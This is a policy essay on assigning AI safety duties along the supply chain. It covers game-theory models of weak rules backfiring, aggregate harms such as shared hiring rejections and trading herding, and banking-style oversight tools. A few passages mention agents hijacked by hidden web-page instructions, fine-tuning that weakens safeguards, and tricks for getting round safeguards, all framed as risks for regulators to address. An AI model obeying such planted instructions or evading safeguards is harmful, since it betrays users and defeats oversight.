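As an illustration, let d = 0.5, r = 2 and c0 = c1 = 1, and suppose the firms can't renegotiate their shares. These numbers have no units and do not describe any real company. The developer's payoff is then b1 − b0², and the specialist's is b1 − (b1 − b0)².

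Without rules, the specialist adds 0.5 of safety, because adding any more would cost more than it earns. The developer foresees this, so it expects final safety of b0 + 0.5 and a payoff of b0 + 0.5 − b0². That payoff is highest when b0 is 0.5, so final safety is 1.0 and each firm gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9, which is less than the firms were already achieving. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9 itself, at a cost of 0.81. That leaves the specialist with 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer collects 0.9 and spends nothing, whereas it would get 0.75 by carrying on as before. It therefore chooses to do no safety work, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

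A minimum of 0.6 for the developer alone works better. The developer contributes exactly 0.6, the specialist adds its usual 0.5, and final safety rises to 1.1. The developer gets 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74 and the specialist gets 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85.

Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1.1 for the specialist give the same final safety. The developer contributes 0.5 and gets 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85, while the specialist has to add 0.6 and gets 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74. So these two policies differ only in which firm pays for the improvement.

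| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Developer 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

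A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety. But with a minimum of 1.1, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit.

In the last row, both firms are better off than without rules. Each firm normally does too little because it pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the extra revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but without a law to make the promise binding, the specialist would earn slightly more by adding 0.5 than the promised 0.6 once the developer had reached 0.6.

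### When a rule backfires

In the paper's terms, a rule backfires if the product ends up less safe than it would have been without regulation. Only a "weak" rule, one that sets the specialist's minimum below the level the firms would have reached anyway, can backfire. In the example, minimums between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire, and those just above 0.75 reduce safety the most. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by carrying on as before.

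Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this kind where both firms get some of the revenue, some minimum for the specialist will backfire. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires. The risk grows with the developer's share of the revenue. With the same costs and total revenue, a developer with a 20% share would cut its work only if the specialist's minimum were above 0.9, while one with an 80% share would do so once the minimum reached about 0.61.

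Safety can still fall when the firms bargain over their revenue shares. In one of the paper's examples, they learn the rule first and then choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff. When the example is rescaled to the numbers used here, the specialist's minimum safety level is 0.98. The firms agree to give the developer about 88% of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.98.

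The final version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), focuses on a fuller model in which the firms also invest in performance. At least one rule for the specialist also backfires in this model if the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. They would unless work on one makes the other too expensive. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of investment, as in the example. The researchers simulated 49,686 games using three ways of bargaining over revenue, and some rules backfired under all three. But the range of such rules was narrow, and the loss of safety was modest. Rules that left both firms better off covered a wider range.

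### Adding downstream duties to developer rules

These results support keeping rules for developers when a legislature adds duties further down the chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues from the economics of accident law that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any that face no liability will tend to do too little.

A developer rule can still fail if its minimum is too low. Suppose the specialist must reach 0.9 and the developer must reach 0.3. The developer can cut its work from 0.5 to 0.3, leave the specialist to make up the difference, and get 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, which is still more than 0.75. Final safety falls to 0.9, just as it did without a developer rule. In this example, the developer's minimum must be at least about 0.39 to prevent the cut.

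The developer's duty also has to cover the kind of safety at issue. Laufer and colleagues represent all of a product's safety with one number, but a real developer can work hard on preventing biological attacks and neglect age bias. A frontier law that deals only with catastrophes would not stop a developer from leaving age bias to the recruitment-software company. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover at least the part of the bias that comes from the base model.

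Another difficulty is that the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model can only make the product safer. In practice, fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues warn. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave it for later work. If a specialist can undo the developer's safety work, a minimum safety standard for the developer no longer guarantees any level of safety in the finished product.

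### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its model for their chatbots. The developer invests in safety training, then each agency negotiates a fee and does further training of its own. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model.

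Each agency has a level of safety training that is most profitable for it, and does whatever the developer has left undone:

agency's own training = max(0, target − developer's useful contribution)

Suppose the target safety level is 100 and the developer contributes 40, so each agency adds 60. A legal minimum of 90 for the agencies' products changes nothing, because the products already reach 100. A minimum of 120 makes the products safer, and Tsoy proves that the developer never responds to such a rule by doing less.

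Rules for developers look less promising under the formula. If the law makes the developer contribute 70, each agency cuts its own training from 60 to 30, and the finished product is no safer. Only a contribution above 100 would make it safer. A moderate rule can still save money, because the developer does once what every agency would otherwise do separately.

Tsoy says the papers disagree partly because the earlier one uses a simple cost function and doesn't model competition or bargaining directly. Laufer and colleagues did examine bargaining, but their firms agree on shares before the developer does any work. Tsoy's firms negotiate afterwards, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers earn less when they pass work on. A large bank might be able to demand a discount for a less safe model, but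 a start-up that pays the standard price probably can't. The start-up might switch to another developer, though, and Laufer and colleagues accept that competition between developers could reduce backfiring.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive out the others. Very strict rules could also make the agencies stop using AI or the developer leave the market.

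Research outside safety also supports the broader idea that a policy for one layer affects investment in another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a developer that sells fine-tuning to two competing firms. Policies that push those firms to cut prices also reduce their return on fine-tuning, so product quality can fall. In the model, such policies help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive.

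### No direct evidence yet

Nobody has tested the backfiring effect on real AI laws. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law" and illustrates the effect with a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then become less careful.

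The 2026 paper also offers some real-world comparisons. In the 1990s, American courts held the internet company Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress responded with Section 230, partly because it feared that companies would stop moderating. These cases show that a partial rule can discourage precautions, but they differ from the model because the penalty fell on the company that had taken precautions.

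Amazon's use of delivery contractors is a closer example. After fatal crashes, Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible, but journalists found that its own policies had put pressure on the contractors. The paper doesn't measure whether Amazon took fewer precautions because the law held contractors responsible.

The EU may provide a better test when its duties for recruitment software start in December 2027. Researchers could measure bias in base models before and after that date, and compare it with faults that the duties don't cover. They would need to start measuring before developers adjust to them.

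Enforcement could change the result too. Laufer and colleagues assume that regulators can see how safe a product is and penalise any shortfall. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) considers vendors that control some of the evidence and have customers who can't easily switch. Such vendors can appear to comply while doing little to reduce harm. Hiring software looks vulnerable to this problem. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), one system may combine a résumé reader, a ranking algorithm and a scoring model from different vendors, and employers rely on the vendors' assurances. With more firms involved, each has more opportunity to leave the work of reducing harm to someone else.

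### Harm that comes from several products

The model of Laufer and colleagues can include several specialists, but it gives each product a separate safety level and revenue. Suppose five recruitment packages all have a safety level of 1.0. Every number in the model would be the same whether they rejected five different groups of suitable applicants or all rejected the same group, so the model can't show whether a rule makes it more or less likely that some applicants are rejected by every package. For the same reason, it leaves out interactions between products, such as two pricing agents that are each safe alone but can keep prices high together.

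To include harms that arise only from many deployments together, a model has to make the result of one firm's choice depend on what other firms choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of monoculture in hiring does this, but it doesn't include a developer that decides how much safety work to leave to its customers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does include one effect that deployers have on each other. A company that checks an AI system carefully produces tools and knowledge that help others, but it pays the whole cost itself. Companies therefore check too little, and would check more if they bore more of the cost of failures. This could justify a duty on deployers even if each one's own use seems fairly safe. The argument still doesn't cover products that make the same mistakes as each other.

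A rule could also make products safer individually but increase the overlap in their mistakes, or do the opposite. In the worked example, the weak rule for the specialist cuts the developer's contribution from 0.5 to zero and raises the specialist's from 0.5 to 0.9. If many specialists each did that work differently, their products might be less safe individually but share fewer mistakes. A stricter rule for the developer could have the reverse effect, particularly if customers did less training of their own, as in Tsoy's model. Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment gives some reason for concern, because developers' post-training improved the models' judgement of qualifications but also made them reject more of the same people. Neither model can predict which effect would be larger, because that depends on how much the specialists' data and methods differ.

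## Choosing who should carry the duty

A legislature could give the duty to prevent an aggregate harm to almost anyone in the value chain, to a regulator, or to several of them at once. Four criteria help with the choice:

- who can see the harm, or could see it if the law made them look;
- who can change its cause;
- what compliance costs, added up over every firm that has the duty;
- how easily firms can avoid it.

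*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends something similar, dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who think accountability makes sense only when one party has both knowledge and control at the same time. One party rarely has both when the harm is aggregate, so a law will usually have to pair a party that can see the harm with one that can do something about it.

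It matters whether the law requires firms to monitor for harms, because a law that punishes only known harms gives them a reason not to. A firm that measures its chatbot's effects creates evidence against itself, and without those measurements it can plausibly say it didn't know.

Compliance cost depends on the number of firms as much as on the work each one does. Suppose a full risk assessment costs a developer €5 million and a modifier only €50,000. Thirteen developers would pay €65 million between them, but 20,000 modifiers would pay €1 billion. If the modifiers only had to register, at €500 each, their total would fall to €10 million. (These prices are invented.)

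Firms can avoid a duty by staying under a threshold, moving abroad, or leaving the work to someone else in the chain, as in the backfiring effect. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that rules aimed at one part of the system tend to push harm towards less visible firms. Paz offers no data, but the possibility is worth checking for each candidate for the duty.

Goemans and colleagues describe five places to act beyond the model: the systems that firms build on models, the companies, the agents, the cloud services, and society's resilience. They want these to supplement rules for models, not replace them. They particularly recommend rules for companies and agents to address aggregate harms, which they call "diffusion effects."

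### Developers as whole companies

A developer that runs its own model does well on the first two criteria if the harm comes from that model. It can look for patterns across thousands of customers and change the model for all of them. There are few such companies, so the total cost is moderate. This option is weakest on avoidance, because current laws attach many duties to individual models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American compute threshold.

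Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A rule like this would almost certainly cover Anthropic, however little computing power went into any one Claude model.

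Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Regulators approve each drug because its maker can do little to make it riskier once it has left the factory. With banks, they supervise the company itself, since a lapse inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, partly because a fault in one model can spread to others that it helps to train or monitor. Risk can also come from hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone.

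Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer might report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs, and between those reports only when it makes a decision that could add substantial risk.

This approach would cover some aggregate harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people could pose systemic risks like those of a large bank, even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might hijack agents in many businesses at once. But their proposal is for frontier risks and would assess each company separately. A developer could report honestly on all its models without knowing that those models reject the same applicants as a competitor's.

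A company might try to stay under the spending limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models from smaller firms, but suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient.

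Goemans and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They say company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models and for industries where responsibility is fragmented. Licensing could also favor established firms, and internal governance can turn into box-ticking. These concessions weaken their recommendation, since fragmented responsibility is a large part of why diffusion effects are hard to prevent.

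### Modifiers, integrators and deployers

Firms further down the supply chain are closer to the cause when the harm comes from how people use a model. A start-up can retrain its version of the model, a recruitment-software company can change its ranking, and an employer can have someone read a sample of the low-ranked applications. The software company may also see applicants who apply to many different employers.

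The difficulty is the number of these firms. Goemans and colleagues say that most products built on frontier models add little to what the models can do, and that requiring their makers to follow frontier safety practices may be neither feasible nor useful. They make an exception for products that are much more capable than the underlying model, such as an advanced coding assistant, although regulators would struggle to identify these. That exception wouldn't help with hiring, because recruitment software can exclude people without making its model any more capable.

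It would make more sense to select integrators by the number of people they affect. A duty could apply to any company whose software screens more than a million applicants a year. Williams and colleagues say a good criterion for regulating modifiers is a reasonable proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game, and not too broad. The number of applicants meets all four tests fairly well. A vendor could split itself into smaller companies to stay under the threshold, but the law could count companies under common control as one.

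Smaller firms could have lighter duties. One option Williams and colleagues list is to require those who modify a model to report safety incidents to its original developer. That would close the gap the AI Act leaves in such reporting.

Placing the duty on deployers requires more caution. Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, to show how costly rules on use can become. It would have required developers, distributors and larger businesses that use AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting jobs, loans and other important services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Drafting the job description with a chatbot might also have required one.

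A narrower definition would remove the silliest results, but each employer would still assess only its own hiring. It would be cheaper to have employers record which product and model they use, and have someone else combine the records.

A regulator can also use deployers to reach their suppliers. Britain's FCA makes financial firms ensure that their outsourcing suppliers cooperate with it and give access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that contracts could do the same for AI, but that suppliers will resist making promises about agents whose behaviour they can't predict. A small shop lacks the bargaining power that a bank may have to insist on such promises.

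Agents raise a further question about who should carry the duty, because harm can come from interactions between different firms' products. Goemans and colleagues propose testing agents together, limiting what they can access, giving each a unique identifier, and setting common communication protocols. Identifiers would help investigators find out which agents took part in a market crash or a rise in prices. Integrators could attach them cheaply, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave them off. A rule requiring identifiers would work better if exchanges and payment companies refused to deal with agents that lacked them.

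### Cloud hosts and model repositories

A few cloud companies run a large share of AI products, and they can cut a customer off. Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of monitoring: checking who customers are, scanning selected activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual computing patterns. A cloud company might inspect a customer's records only if suspicious content coincided with a sudden rise in computing. Goemans and colleagues doubt this would be legally or commercially practical, because of privacy law, confidential business data and the cost of scanning.

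Even if monitoring by cloud hosts could catch misuse that stands out from ordinary activity, it could miss an aggregate harm, which can consist entirely of ordinary activity. For example, a thousand recruitment products that all make the same mistake look to a cloud host like a thousand normal customers.

A better duty for cloud hosts would be to tell a regulator how many customers run each model and in which industries, which they could do without reading anyone's data. This would be cheap and would show where dependence on one model is growing, but it would miss customers who rent bare machines and install their own models. The duties that cloud hosts already have under Britain's critical-supplier regime concern disruption and failure, not mistakes shared across many deployments.

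Model repositories, the websites where developers publish models for others to download, could carry a similar duty to keep records. They could require each uploader to name the base model, publish a record of which models were built from which, and warn people who downloaded a model if someone later found a serious fault. They could also refuse to host models that uploaders advertise for illegal uses. These measures wouldn't cost much, but a repository can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, and an uploader can lie about a model's origin or use another site.

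### Sectoral regulators and tools from banking

A regulator that already watches a whole market usually meets the first two criteria better than any single firm. Finance is the clearest case, and several recent papers propose new tools for it.

Banking rules focus on the size of institutions and the concentration of the market. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) argues that the main danger from funds run by algorithms depends instead on how closely their forecasting errors match. A hundred small funds that make the same errors could be more dangerous than a few large ones that make different errors. Regulators already require funds to check their models one by one, and the paper suggests using those checks to compare funds with each other. It argues that asking funds to differ would probably achieve little, because no fund pays the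 full cost of being like the rest.

A regulator could make firms that deploy AI pay for some of the risk they create together. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a capital surcharge for highly correlated models. For example, a bank that normally has to back a position with €10 million of its own money might need €11 million if its model behaved like most others. The paper also suggests stress tests in which every firm's AI receives the same extreme signal. These ideas come from a theoretical model, so nobody knows yet how large a surcharge would have to be.

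Ordering firms to use different models would be riskier. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) suggests that firms report a "model diversity ratio", but it cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board that diversity rules that are too strict could make firms more alike. If a regulator tried to ensure variety by approving only three kinds of model, firms that now use ten kinds would end up with three. Diversity is also hard to measure when developers keep how their models work secret.

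The same reasoning applies to security. If many firms depend on one supplier, each benefits when the supplier is better protected but would rather others paid for it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that regulators can't secure the system one institution at a time.

An advantage of these tools is that they don't depend on how advanced a model is. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, long before language models were used for trading.

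Few other regulators have comparable data or powers, and a narrow remit can stop them from addressing the cause of a harm. When Ofcom investigated X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine the risk that users would come across them on the platform. But according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, its powers didn't cover the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

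### A public body that watches the whole

Some harms are spread across too many companies and sectors for any of these parties to notice. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a public coordinator that would collect reports from all the leading developers and look for problems they share. It would track what the companies have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers and testing methods. If the same trick for getting round safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period, the coordinator would raise an alarm that neither company could have raised alone.

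Mehta borrows six tools from banking. One is a tier for "Systemically Important AI Institutions", companies whose failure would damage the wider AI ecosystem. Another tightens controls when capabilities advance quickly and relaxes them when progress slows.

The proposal covers only systems that developers use internally. Mehta calls released products a natural second phase, but the method would need changes before it suited aggregate harm. One of its main measures is:

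compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A modest model trained with 10²⁴ operations, with an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 1, would score 2 × 10²³. A frontier agent trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.1, would score 10²⁵, or 50 times as much. That ranking may be sensible if the worry is an agent getting out of control, but the widely used model is more likely to cause shared hiring mistakes.

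Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. AI also changes within weeks or months, and no central bank can provide emergency money if the safeguards fail. Regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between banks, and comparable figures for AI don't exist yet. A dashboard of rough estimates could therefore give false assurance.

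The state might also misuse the coordinator, for example by using safety reports for surveillance or punishing companies that fall out of political favor. Mehta would limit what data the coordinator can collect and use, allow appeals to the courts, and make the legislature renew the coordinator's powers periodically.

A public body is the best candidate for detecting aggregate harm. Ross and colleagues recommend testing each model and also checking how deployed models correlate as a population. No company has both the access and the incentive to do the second check. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost of a public body unless the law charges the industry. Companies can't easily avoid the body if it has the right to demand access. But a body that can only publish reports cannot change any model, so it needs either the power to order a correction or a regulator that will act on its findings.

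Finding enough experts is another problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says the necessary knowledge may exist only inside the major AI companies, and raises the possibility of requiring them to do the analysis. Mehta wants the state to employ its own specialists to verify what companies tell it. Mehta's approach is better for mistakes shared by several companies, because no single company could do the analysis without its competitors' data.

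#### Societal resilience

The last of the five layers, societal resilience, helps people cope with a harm and recover from it rather than preventing it. Goemans and colleagues' examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, in case someone uses AI to design a pathogen, and the UK AI Security Institute's work on how autonomous agents might destabilise finance.

In hiring, a public employment service could introduce suitable applicants to employers directly, so that nobody depended entirely on screening software. This would help even if nobody had worked out which models shared a mistake. But it would not correct the shared mistakes, and it would move the cost to the public, so it is better as a backstop to a duty on firms than as a substitute for one.

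Goemans and colleagues accept that critics may call this range of measures premature. Spreading effort across companies, agents and cloud services could leave each short of resources and produce a patchwork of rules. They don't claim all their ideas are ready to use, but argue that governments that wait until model-level rules have plainly failed will have nothing else in place.

### When one correction reaches every product

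If a single model underlies most of the products in a market, the duty should stay with its developer. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 recruitment products run on one hosted model that marks down applicants with career gaps. The developer can improve all 8,000 products by correcting the model once. Otherwise, thousands of software companies would each have to find, understand and correct the fault, and many would not.

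The other criteria also favor keeping a duty on developers. Caputo (2025) says the traditional approach kept the burden on a few large companies, which could best bear it, rather than on users. In the game theory, a weak rule that covers only downstream firms can make products less safe. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive AI systems use models at or near the frontier, so the base model remains an important place to intervene.

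This argument holds only if the fault comes from the base model and customers' own fine-tuning hasn't replaced or reintroduced it. The developer must also be able to update the products, which it can't do once customers have downloaded an open-weight model. A bad correction spreads as fast as a good one, so the developer should test each correction on some customers before giving it to all of them.

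Correcting a model's mistake doesn't make the products built on it any less alike. If 8,000 products still rank applicants in the same way, they will share the model's next mistake too. A dominant developer might vary its model between customers. Ross and colleagues mention training models for diversity and slightly altering their inputs, but they call it an open question how to do this without making the models less capable.

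### When no developer can remove the harm alone

The case for a developer duty is much weaker when the harm comes from likeness among several companies' models. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of the trading agents in a market. Agents on the same model react identically, and the reactions of any two different models have a correlation of 0.5. If σ² is the variance of one model's reactions, the variance of the market's average reaction is:

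[5 + (20 × 0.5)]σ² ÷ 25 = 0.6σ²

The 5 counts each model once, and the 20 counts every pairing of two different models in both orders. If one developer makes its model react independently of the others, only 12 of those pairings are still correlated:

[5 + (12 × 0.5)]σ² ÷ 25 = 0.44σ²

If all five models reacted independently, the variance would be 0.2σ², so one developer acting alone can achieve only two-fifths of the possible reduction. It would also have to know how its competitors' models react, and it might lose customers if making its model different made it less accurate. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem among deployers, who each want the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

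The developers could try to agree on how their models should differ, but competition authorities might object to rivals coordinating their products. A regulator is better placed to compare the models and decide which changes are worth making.

Hiring is a partial exception. An applicant is shut out completely only if every employer rejects them, so one developer can end that total exclusion by correcting a shared mistake. But the applicant then has a chance with only some employers, which may have a dozen vacancies for a thousand people in the same position.

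Developers have even less control when the harm comes from how customers use a model. When petrol stations' agents keep prices high, the model may be doing what the stations want. The developer could forbid customers from instructing the model to keep prices high, but the stations could switch to another model. A competition authority's order would apply to all the stations, whichever model they use.

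### Where four harms lead

Who should carry a duty often depends on a judgement that the evidence hasn't settled. In hiring, the unsettled question is whether an applicant whom every employer rejects has suffered a harm worth preventing if someone else fills the job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of exclusion. If they are right, ordinary duties on each vendor and employer to avoid bias and errors would be enough. But if the loss to a stronger applicant whom every employer rejects counts as a harm, somebody has to compare products from different vendors, and only a public body is likely to have the access to do so.

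A surcharge for similar models makes sense as a response to financial herding only if AI agents act more alike than the people they replace. Limits on borrowing are useful either way, so financial regulators can adopt them without waiting to find out.

It is unclear whether chatbots cause distress and isolation or attract people who are already unhappy. Measurement is how to find out, so a duty to measure doesn't depend on the answer. The company that runs the service should have that duty once it has enough users, whether or not it trained the model. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover OpenAI but could miss a popular chatbot that a small company built cheaply on an open-weight model. Thousands of small apps would still fall below a threshold based on users, so a public body would also need to survey the population.

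For sexualised images, the operator should be responsible whatever its size, as under the EU's ban. The law also needs help from the companies that small sites rely on. How much the law should count on those companies depends on whether cutting off a site reduces the number of images or only sends its users elsewhere.

| Harm | Do developer rules cover it? | Who could see it? | Who could act? | Where the duty should go | Judgement that decides it |
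|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every employer rejects the same suitable applicants | Not in the US; arguable in the EU for one advanced model, weak for several | Large software vendors, in part; a public body that tests many products | Software vendors; developers, for faults in the base model | A public body compares products; large vendors must give access and correct shared mistakes, and developers correct inherited ones | Is exclusion a harm if someone else gets the job? |
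| Trading agents sell together | Not in the US without listed conduct; arguable in the EU | Financial regulators | Financial regulators and trading firms | Financial regulators, with a duty on firms to name their models and test their agents together | Do agents act more alike than human traders? |
| A chatbot slightly harms many users | Not in the US; weak in the EU unless it amounts to manipulation | The company that runs the chatbot; a public body, through surveys | The company that runs it | The company, once it has enough users, with a regulator checking its figures | Does the chatbot cause the harm or attract people already in distress? |
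| Small models make sexualised images of real people | Mostly not, because the models are below the thresholds; the EU's separate ban applies at any size | Victims, and investigators who test each service | Operators; app stores, web hosts, payment companies and repositories | The operator at any size, with a duty on the companies it relies on to cut it off | Does cutting off a site reduce the harm or move it? |
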